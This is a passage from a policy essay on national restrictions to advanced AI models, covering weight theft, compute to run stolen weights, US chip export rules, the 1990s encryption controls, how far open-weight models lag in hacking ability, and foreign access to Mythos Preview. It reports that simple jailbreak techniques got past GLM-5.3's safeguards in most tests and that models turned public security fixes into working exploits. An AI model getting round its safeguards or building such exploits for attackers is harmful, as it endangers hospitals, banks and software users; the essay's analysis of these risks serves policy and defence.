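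The absence of a public case is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, because a victim may not notice a theft or may keep quiet about it. The accusations about distillation are slightly better evidence, because a company that already had Claude's weights would have had little reason to collect 28.8 million of Claude's answers through false accounts. However, RAND did its study before models could find and exploit software flaws as well as Mythos Preview does, and both the laboratories and their attackers now have much better tools.

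Stolen weights are also usually less likely to spread than leaked ones. The people who leaked LLaMA and Mistral's model gave them to everyone, but a state that stole the weights of a leading model would have good reason to keep them secret, since publishing them would help its rivals and reveal the theft. Whether one copy outside a national limit defeats it therefore depends on what the limit is for. A secret copy in Beijing would defeat a US restriction meant to keep a model from China's army, but it might make almost no difference to one meant to keep the model from criminals.

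### What it takes to run a stolen model

Weights are no use without enough computing power, and how much a model needs depends mostly on its size. Before it can answer anything, a computer has to hold the weights in fast memory, and the amount is roughly:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8

Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of this memory. The table gives rough requirements for models stored at 8 bits per parameter, including some extra memory for computation.

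| Parameters | Memory for the weights | Hardware to run one copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 7 gigabytes | A good laptop |
| 70 billion | 70 gigabytes | Two H100 chips |
| 405 billion | 405 gigabytes | Eight H100 chips, in one server |
| 2 trillion | 2,000 gigabytes | 32 H100 chips, in four servers |

At the price Solaiman and colleagues gave for eight chips, the 32 in the last row would cost about $800,000, so most individuals and small hospitals could not afford to buy the hardware for the largest models. But someone who wants a model for a week can rent the chips. At an assumed $3 an hour each, all 32 would cost about $100 an hour, which a successful ransomware gang could easily afford. The gang would still need someone with the skill to run one model across four servers, but that skill is not rare.

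Criminals who rent computing power depend on a cloud company, which can check who its customers are and close their accounts, though it normally can't see what they ask a model they installed themselves. The International Center for Law & Economics thinks the debate over controls pays too much attention to chips and too little to cloud services, identity systems and monitoring. These are useful places to look for misuse of a model with 2 trillion parameters, but they don't help with a model that runs on a laptop.

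People who use leaked weights also miss out on the updates, repairs and support that large developers give their customers. This would deter a bank, which would also not want to tell a regulator that it was using a leaked model. It would hardly deter a state's hackers, because they can maintain the software themselves. The lack of support therefore mostly discourages users whom the limits were not meant to stop.

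Hardware becomes less of an obstacle as smaller models improve. A week after LLaMA leaked, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran its smallest version on an ordinary MacBook, partly by storing the weights at four bits each. Developers have since made small models much stronger, often by distilling larger ones. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms have already undermined the assumption that advanced chips are a permanent chokepoint, and that small models are becoming more valuable as people use them for specific tasks.

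A government should therefore ask how small a model can be and still have the ability that worries it. If designing a dangerous virus takes a model of 2 trillion parameters, then for a while many people will lack the hardware to run a leaked copy. Some hacking skills need only a much smaller model, since even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the attack in the Amazon report.

### Computing power as the remaining lever

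Khawam (2026), a Lawfare contributor, accepts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate because they are physical objects that can't be copied online, and only a few companies make them. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2025), a Washington think tank, adds that the United States and its close partners control most of the large cloud services and the machines needed to make the chips.

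The US government tightened its chip controls in November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, which let them use hardware they could not legally import. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to stop companies from using such rentals to get around its existing restrictions on shipments.

The rule that repealed the Diffusion Rule also restricts remote access to advanced chips. An exporter now needs a licence to send these chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster points out that the rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later turns them over to such customers. Data centres that were already serving these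 customers have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule exempts the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies, and that Commerce may penalise countries that tolerate evasion.

A "large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

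This is a tight limit for training. It would take 760 H100s more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, running day and night at 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed. Both the old American rule and the Chinese draft use that number of operations to mark out the largest models. The limit fits the chip rule's stated aim, which *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes as making it harder for these companies to train advanced models.

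The limit is very loose for running a finished model. The same 760 chips could run 23 copies of the 2-trillion-parameter model in the table, or 95 copies of the 405-billion-parameter one. The threshold also applies separately to each data centre, or to each group of centres linked closely enough to work as one. A company training a model needs its chips close together with fast connections between them, so it can't easily spread the work over ten unrelated sites. Copies of a finished model don't need to communicate with each other, so they could run at ten sites in ten countries.

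So the rule does much more to stop a Chinese company from building the next leading model than to stop it from using a leaked one. The rule would still matter if the company wanted to use the leaked model on a huge scale, because twenty-three copies might be enough for a team of hackers but far too few for a service with 100 million customers. The rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, so it has no effect on a criminal in a country without an arms embargo.

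China also has a lot of chips already. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of over 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. If each chip uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is about 750,000 to a million chips. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, China has enough of them to run thousands of copies of any leaked model.

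Some of China's chip supply is legal. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department began to consider sales of certain chips to China case by case. The policy applies to chips with limited memory speed and a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, according to Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips*. The conditions published in the Federal Register cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. A cap like this slows the growth of China's computing power but still leaves China with a good deal of it.

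Once a model's weights are out, controls on chips can still limit how many copies a rival country runs and how easily it improves on the model. But they can't stop the country from running it, and they become less effective as small models improve.

### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried to keep software from spreading before. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. American companies could freely sell only weakened versions abroad. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered Americans an edition with 128-bit keys and most foreigners one with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the American edition was far harder to break. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit Netscape message in eight days using the spare time of about 120 computers.

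Strong encryption spread despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case without charges. The controls applied to source code on a disk but not in a printed book, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe bought the code of a later version on paper and scanned thousands of pages. Foreign companies also wrote their own encryption software. The US government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

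The weakened versions were the most lasting result. Programmers had built support for them into the software that connects browsers to websites, and much of it was still there 15 years later. In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK. Someone who could intercept a connection could trick the browser and the website into using an old export-grade key, then break that key in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing power. More than a third of the secure web servers that browsers trusted were vulnerable at first. Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) described a related attack, Logjam, which worked against 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular. Many of the people exposed were Americans, whom the policy was supposed to protect.

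The comparison between encryption and AI holds best for models that are small enough to run on ordinary computers and whose weights are already public. A limit on these models would mostly restrict law-abiding companies, as the encryption rules did, while everyone else used the copies already abroad.

The argument that national limits are futile is much weaker for a large closed model than for encryption. In the 1990s, a competent programmer could write strong encryption in a few hundred lines from a published description of the method and run it on any personal computer. Nobody can reconstruct the weights of a leading model from a paper about it. A rival has to steal them or spend a great deal of money training its own model, and then needs many chips to run it. Secrecy can therefore protect a model's weights in a way that it could not protect a cipher whose mathematics was already published.

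Encryption also mainly protects the person who uses it. When a foreign bank got strong encryption, its customers were safer and few Americans were worse off, apart from the police and intelligence agencies. A model that can break into networks is useful to a foreign bank but endangers everyone else's networks. So although the encryption controls did more harm than good, that is not a strong reason to expect the same of a limit on such a model.

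The legal precedent from that period, *Bernstein*, applies only partly to AI models. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still consider a restriction on publishing open models to be a prior restraint, or advance ban on publication.

FREAK and Logjam are a warning about one kind of national limit, a deliberately weaker edition for foreigners. The same attack could not happen with AI models, because they don't negotiate a common level of strength as browsers and websites do. But American hospitals and banks depend on free software written by programmers all over the world. If the programmers abroad had to use a model that was worse at finding security flaws, more flaws would stay in the software that Americans use too.

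## How long does a restricted model stay ahead, and is the time used?

Restricting a closed model protects little once anyone can download an equally capable one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Whether four months is enough depends on how much software people can repair in that time.

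### How AISI measured the lead

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which the institute thought might be the best open-weight models at hacking. It then found the closed models with the most similar results and counted the months between the release dates.

Most of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or exploiting a flaw in a website. The easiest are suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the eight hardest usually require a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released that February. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

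AISI also had the models attack simulated networks. In one simulation, The Last Ones, taking over a corporate network of about 20 machines requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been the best closed model at hacking. So the seven-month figure describes the best open-weight model, and others were further behind.

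AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model might also stall because it loses track of a long plan, not because it lacks hacking skill. But a real attack on a hospital takes many steps too, so the longer gap may be the more realistic one. The simulated networks had no staff or software defending them, which made them easier to attack than well-defended real ones. But AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, as a determined attacker would.

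The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI had therefore measured how long it took to match February's models, and it warned that this did not predict when anyone would match April's.

### Why the estimates differ

Other estimates of the lead range from two to eight months. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing body, agreed with AISI that GLM-5.2 hacked about as well as Opus 4.6, but found GLM-5.2's overall ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models.

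Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index of ability, found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a gap of six to seven months on a version of the index limited to cybersecurity. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, measured in days on a different general index.

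| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability | Behind the best closed models by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI, tested April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best at each date since January | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
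| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 days by December 3 |

Some of this variation comes from measuring different abilities. A developer can catch up in programming and still be well behind in hacking. The choice of open-weight model matters too, since DeepSeek V4 Pro was worse at hacking than GLM-5.2.

The gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3, simply because 29 more days had passed. The passage of time also explains much of Epoch's larger figure for hacking. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Those models were six or seven months old in mid-October, but only about four to six months old in late August, when Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights. The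 gap at release matters most to defenders, because that is when attackers get the model.

Benchmarks also go out of date, so *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against judging all models on one fixed set. The gap between open and closed models appears to be zero on an old test that every good model passes, and enormous on a very hard test that only the newest closed model can pass.

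Raschka compares open-weight models only with closed models that the public could use, and notes that the laboratories may have had equally good private models earlier. Anthropic announced its restricted model Mythos Preview on April 7 and never offered it to the public, so measuring its lead from a public release would miss the months in which Glasswing's partners were using it.

### When did Mythos Preview lose its lead?

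On September 29, Anthropic announced in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could build a complete exploit without human help. If GLM-5.3's weights were released in late August as planned, Mythos Preview had a lead of just under five months.

Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 had not quite caught up. Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, five points more than GLM-5.3, although some of the index's scores come from only a few tests. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model but short of the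 leading closed ones. According to Axios, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark about finding known flaws but lost to both on one about exploiting them.

Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product and has an interest in making GLM-5.3 look dangerous, but others can easily check its claim about safeguards.

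### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish its weights on July 27. Arena, which ranks models by comparing their answers, placed it above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). In Arena's general text ranking, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model until June, and cost 40% less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasts this with the earlier American belief that China was six to 12 months behind. Moonshot itself, however, said that K3 trailed the best closed models.

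Government testers found a much larger gap in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The most capable models turned 20 of these, on average, into exploits that could run any code the attacker chose. K3 produced no such exploits. In The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

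Despite those averages, K3 took over the whole simulated network in one of its ten attempts, so the testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks if someone first gave it access. Even one success in ten is worrying, because an attacker can easily retry after a failure.

The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public can use those models only with the safeguards on, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. So for a criminal without vetted access, K3 may have been a more useful hacking tool than a closed model with far better scores.

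Moonshot seems to have published K3's weights on schedule, on July 27. Raschka puts K3 at 95 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out, and July 27 was 95 days after GPT-5.5's release. The US government accuses Moonshot of closing part of the gap by distilling Claude, and The Decoder thinks K3's weak hacking results fit that accusation. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind at release.

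As of December 3, K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's index, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1. If only American developers had published weights, the leading closed models would have had about three more months before an open-weight model caught up. An American rule that delayed American weights would therefore have added almost no time to that lead in 2026, because Chinese open-weight models were catching up first.

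A restricted model may keep a longer lead over criminals who have only home computers than over a well-equipped gang with access to servers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models within a year. That estimate is more than a year old.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic credits Project Glasswing with finding more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. But a hospital using the affected software is no safer until someone confirms the flaw and writes and releases a fix, and the hospital installs it.

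Some companies got through most of these steps quickly. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. The improvement had started before Mythos. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in February, 14 of them severe, and that Mozilla sent repairs to hundreds of millions of users. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also gives some credit to its engineers, who had become much better at directing the models and discarding false alarms.

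The security company Palo Alto Networks scanned more than 130 of its products in about a month. *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense* reports that it found 75 real flaws, over seven times its usual monthly number, and repaired them all. Lee Klarich, its technology chief, expected organisations to have three to five months before attackers gained similar abilities, and GLM-5.3 was released about when he predicted.

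Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks are favourable cases, since they write their own software and employ people who can fix it. Even so, Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after releasing a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. Hospitals have a harder time. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The programmer who blogs as jyn thinks AI can now find and write fixes fast enough, and that the hard part is getting people to install them.

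Publishing a repair can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox repairs, and it built working exploits from eight. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 Windows repairs, without access to the Windows source code.

By autumn, an open-weight model could do similar work. In an experiment for Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and Barry gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had put in Firefox's public code but not yet sent to users (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from anyone who visited it. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

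The experiment cost more than this suggests. The researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, mostly on building a realistic test environment and on preliminary trials. The attacks on the latest versions also depended on a separate unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27. The researchers spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, and those failed. But an attacker can afford many failures if one success works on Firefox's 200 million users.

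Mozilla now updates Firefox every week. If a fix enters the public code just after one update, users may wait seven days to get it. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit from it then has five days to use the exploit, plus however long each user takes to install the update. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes secret until they are ready to ship, which is harder for free software that volunteers develop in public.

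So many critical flaws were disclosed in late October that people started calling it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, notes reports that emergency security teams were strained, but interprets the strain as a sign that the system was working. A rise in disclosures could mean that defenders are finding old flaws before criminals do. It also means that every hospital and bank has more fixes to install at once, so the number of flaws found and the number still unfixed can rise together.

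### From lead time to exposure

The lead and the time needed for defence can be combined in a simple formula:

months of exposure = time to find flaws + time to repair them + time to install the repairs − lead

Defenders have time to spare if they finish before the restricted model's lead ends. Suppose, for illustration, that finding the flaws takes two months, repairing them takes one, and installing the repairs takes two, for a total of five months. If the lead is four months, AISI's shorter figure, people are exposed for one month. If it is seven months, AISI's longer figure, defenders finish two months early.

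| Illustrative case | Time needed for defence | Four-month lead | Seven-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything goes to plan | 5 months | 1 month exposed | 2 months to spare |
| Installation takes six months | 9 months | 5 months exposed | 2 months exposed |
| Defenders get the model three months late | 8 months | 4 months exposed | 1 month exposed |
| The weights leak after one month | 5 months | 4 months exposed | 4 months exposed |

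Slow installation of security fixes is as harmful as a very short lead. Companies that make hospital software could get a model on the first day, and hospitals could still be exposed for months because the fixes hadn't been installed. If the model leaks early, the length of the original lead no longer matters, because attackers don't have to wait for another developer to catch up.

The formula assumes that everyone installs the repairs on the same day, but some people update immediately and others take years. Suppose the repairs are ready after three months, and each month after that, half of the machines that still need them get them. Then 50% of the machines are still vulnerable after four months, and about 6% after seven months, or about 6,000 machines out of 100,000. A seven-month lead is a great improvement, but it doesn't leave everyone two months to spare.

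The lead also doesn't help with flaws that defenders find after the open-weight model is out. From then on, each time a repair is released, attackers can try to exploit it before users install it, as in the Firefox experiment. A government that wants to shorten that delay should pay for faster updates, which would help no matter which model attackers use.

### Why biology is different

None of these estimates measures how long closed models stay ahead in dangerous biology, and AISI warns against applying its hacking result to other abilities. The question is still urgent because AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models already outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment failed.

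Even with the same lead, defenders would gain less in biology than in software, because vaccines reach people much more slowly than patches reach machines. If a patch causes problems, the company can replace it the next day. A vaccine needs trials, factories and staff to give the injections, and each person has to agree to have one. A patch also removes the flaw, but nobody can remove the human body's vulnerability to infection.

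Suppose a vaccine against a new threat takes three years to develop and distribute. A four-month lead would leave people exposed for 32 months, and a seven-month lead for 29. The extra three months, which decided the outcome for software, would make little difference here.

Attackers face more obstacles in biology too. A hacker can do everything from a computer, but someone making a virus needs equipment, materials and practical skill, none of which come with the model weights. Some biological defences make use of these obstacles and can be ready much sooner than a vaccine. If companies that sell synthetic DNA could start checking all their orders within six months, they would be ready a month before a seven-month lead ended, but two months after a four-month lead ended. In biology, the lead is therefore best used to control supplies, while vaccine work continues long after the lead ends.

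Safeguards on open-weight models are unlikely to extend that lead much, since people can remove them. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in its comparison.

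## What exclusion costs those left out and those who exclude

A restricted model gives defenders a temporary lead, which helps only those who get access before the lead ends. The early partners for Mythos Preview were mainly US agencies, companies and banks, although the UK's AI Security Institute could also test the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Anthropic soon proposed expanding access from about 50 organisations to 120. ORF Middle East, a branch of an Indian think tank, reports that the White House blocked the plan, citing national security and limited computing power.

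### Who had to wait

India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met the heads of the country's banks on April 23, Surabhi reported in *Mythos impact* (2026). ORF Middle East calls this an emergency meeting, while the state broadcaster called it "high-level" in News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026). Both say she called the threat unprecedented. She told the banks to hire the best security specialists they could find, report suspicious activity at once to India's cybersecurity agency CERT-In, and set up a way to share warnings in real time.

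Singapore's government told parliament on May 5 that it had no access to Mythos and knew of no local bank that did. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, said the government did "not assume that we will always have early access to every frontier model". Officials could not test Mythos themselves, so they relied on published evaluations, intelligence about attacks, and partners who had the model. But in the transcript from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI, 2026), Tan does not seem to be pleading for access. He thought that GPT-5.5, which was easier to get, had comparable hacking ability, and he expected open models to catch up within months. Most of his advice to companies covered basics, such as knowing which systems they own and installing software fixes faster.

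The European Union pressed harder. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission asking for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a hearing, citing short notice. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer its own security model to the Commission in a letter from George Osborne, the former British chancellor who was leading OpenAI's talks, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

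At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA's access became public only on September 10, in Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

The June order can't explain the whole delay, because it lasted 18 days and ENISA waited about 100. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the EU as losing the model days after Anthropic offered it. Anthropic was still coordinating international access with the US government in July, which probably took up some of the time. The Europeans also had work to do. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source who wanted a framework for secure access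 on the European side first, and heise online reports that the two sides were also negotiating how much access Anthropic itself would have to EU systems.

These problems don't always take months to solve. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and ENISA had it within about a week.

The timing of India's access is less clear. On June 6, Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that some Indian agencies and companies had joined Glasswing. On July 3, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, said that India was still talking to the Americans about access. The two accounts may concern different bodies, and the June order came between them. CERT-In had access by November 3, when officials said they would test the model slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to Free Press Journal's *India's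 Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026).

| Public body | Access in April and May 2026 | Later in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Continued to test leading models |
| ENISA (EU) | No | Testing Mythos 5 by September 10 |
| CERT-In (India) | No | Access by November 3, for limited tests |
| Singapore's government | No | In July, planned to rely on several suppliers |

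Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already released.

### What the delay cost defenders

Glasswing was supposed to give defenders a head start, but ENISA and CERT-In may have had little of it left when they got Mythos 5. If Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August as planned, attackers could download a model roughly comparable to Mythos Preview about two weeks before ENISA got access and about two months before CERT-In did.

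Excluded countries still benefited from Glasswing, because banks in Mumbai and Singapore run many of the same operating systems and browsers as banks in New York and can install the same fixes. The organisations that joined in June were based in more than 15 countries, and Anthropic said most of these organisations provided critical infrastructure to many more.

However, nobody in California will scan the software that an Indian bank wrote for itself, so the bank needs the model or a contractor who has it. Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports Krishnan's estimate that India could do 60% to 70% of its planned security testing with models it already had. This is one official's rough figure, but it suggests that a country without Mythos still has some defence. The rest of the testing may well include the flaws that are hardest to find.

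An unrepaired flaw abroad can also hurt the country that withheld the model. In June 2017, Russian military hackers put malware called NotPetya into an update of M.E.Doc, accounting software from a small Ukrainian company. The malware spread from offices in Ukraine through the networks of multinational firms, and the American drug maker Merck put its losses at $1.4 billion. The Ukrainian company would probably not have been on anyone's list of trusted partners. That is a reason to let large foreign customers and national agencies use the model to scan the software they depend on, since they have the motive and the staff to do it.

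Chatham House argues that if foreign governments and safety institutes can't test a model, there will be fewer independent findings about it, and officials will be worse at working together in a shared crisis such as a global financial crash.

### The experts' letter

Two days after the June order, cybersecurity experts published an open letter asking the Trump administration to lift the order. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the letter. Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) carried an Associated Press count of more than 100 signatories, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put the number at nearly 150.

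The signatories argued that security teams needed AI to repair new code and decades of old code "faster than our adversaries". They pointed out that Fable 5's safeguards were so aggressive that security people had joked about them on launch day. Defense One (2026) reports four recommendations from the signatories for future policy, including that regulators should consult industry and academia through a democratic rule-making process, enforce rules transparently, and give companies time to fix a problem.

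Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings and wrote that the prompts in them supported defensive work and did not involve mass exploitation. She also wrote that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic's later filter interrupts more harmless coding than before, which suggests she was right about the fix.

Some of the predictions were too gloomy. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research", and Moussouris doubted that companies could release any new leading models under such a policy. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public less than a month later, and by August both companies were offering defenders more help. The government had backed down by then, so we don't know what a longer restriction would have done.

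The letter is better evidence about cutting off defenders in general than about excluding foreigners, because Americans had lost Fable 5 too when Anthropic could not check nationality. If the order had worked as written, most of the American signatories could have kept using Fable 5, while their foreign colleagues would have lost it. The order would also have hurt Anthropic itself. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American laboratories at up to 70%, so a strict ban on foreigners could stop much of a company's technical staff from using its own model.

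### Do cut-offs send customers elsewhere?

Graylin and Rosenwasser's main argument is that cutting off foreign customers would drive them to America's main rival, even though the policy is meant to preserve America's lead. Hundreds of millions of people have built American models into their work. Once Washington shows that it can cut them off overnight, every foreign government and business has a reason to look for alternatives, and the easiest to find are Chinese and open-weight models.

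Graylin and Rosenwasser support this with events from the weeks after the order, which they say were no coincidence. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, promising access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

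But Z.ai must have started work on GLM-5.2 months before the order. The order may have influenced the release date and certainly improved the sales pitch. The national models built on Qwen in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also came before the order, since both date from 2025. Sakana's slogan is more informative, because a company pays to advertise what it thinks buyers worry about, but it doesn't show that anyone bought the model for that reason.

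Their strongest number comes from OpenRouter, a service software developers use to send requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But most of the rise came before the order. ORF Middle East reports that Chinese models already had over 45% of OpenRouter's weekly traffic in April, two months earlier. Comparing that 45% with the 61% doesn't show how much has changed since April, because the first figure covers the whole platform and the second covers only the top models.

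Price explains a lot of the rise. DeepSeek launched V4-Pro in April at about a seventh of the price of Claude Opus 4.7, and two of the most popular Chinese models for programming were free in some tools. OpenRouter counts tokens, so it also makes cheap models look more important than they are commercially. Suppose every Chinese model cost a seventh as much per token as every other model. Then 45% of the tokens would bring in only about 10% of the money:

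(0.45 / 7) / (0.45 / 7 + 0.55) ≈ 0.10

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they chose a service that makes switching easy. The data don't include customers with direct contracts, such as large banks.

A better test would compare foreign customers with American ones before and after June 12. Both groups saw the same prices and lost the same models, but foreign customers had more reason to fear another order. If they moved to Chinese models faster than Americans, the difference would be a fair estimate of the order's effect. No one appears to have made this comparison yet.

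In its reply to parliament on July 7, MDDI said that Singapore would keep access to a range of models from several providers, and that the most advanced ones matter for only a small part of demand, such as research and cybersecurity. In Canada, where the government had received access to Mythos only that month, Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, which sells an alternative, called the order a "massive wake-up call", as Rieger reported in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (2026). In *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the German Marshall Fund expects Europe to move its national security data gradually to European systems while businesses keep using American ones.

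ENISA and CERT-In kept asking for Mythos after the order and took it when they could. The first substitute the Commission obtained also came from an American company, OpenAI. I think foreign governments want a second supplier for ordinary work but still want the best American model for the hardest security work.

Buyers who switch to a Chinese model still depend on a foreign supplier. ORF Middle East points out that buyers can't rule out hidden faults in an open-weight model if they can't see how the developer trained it, and that Beijing could hold back future versions.

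### Poorer countries and the open-weight paradox

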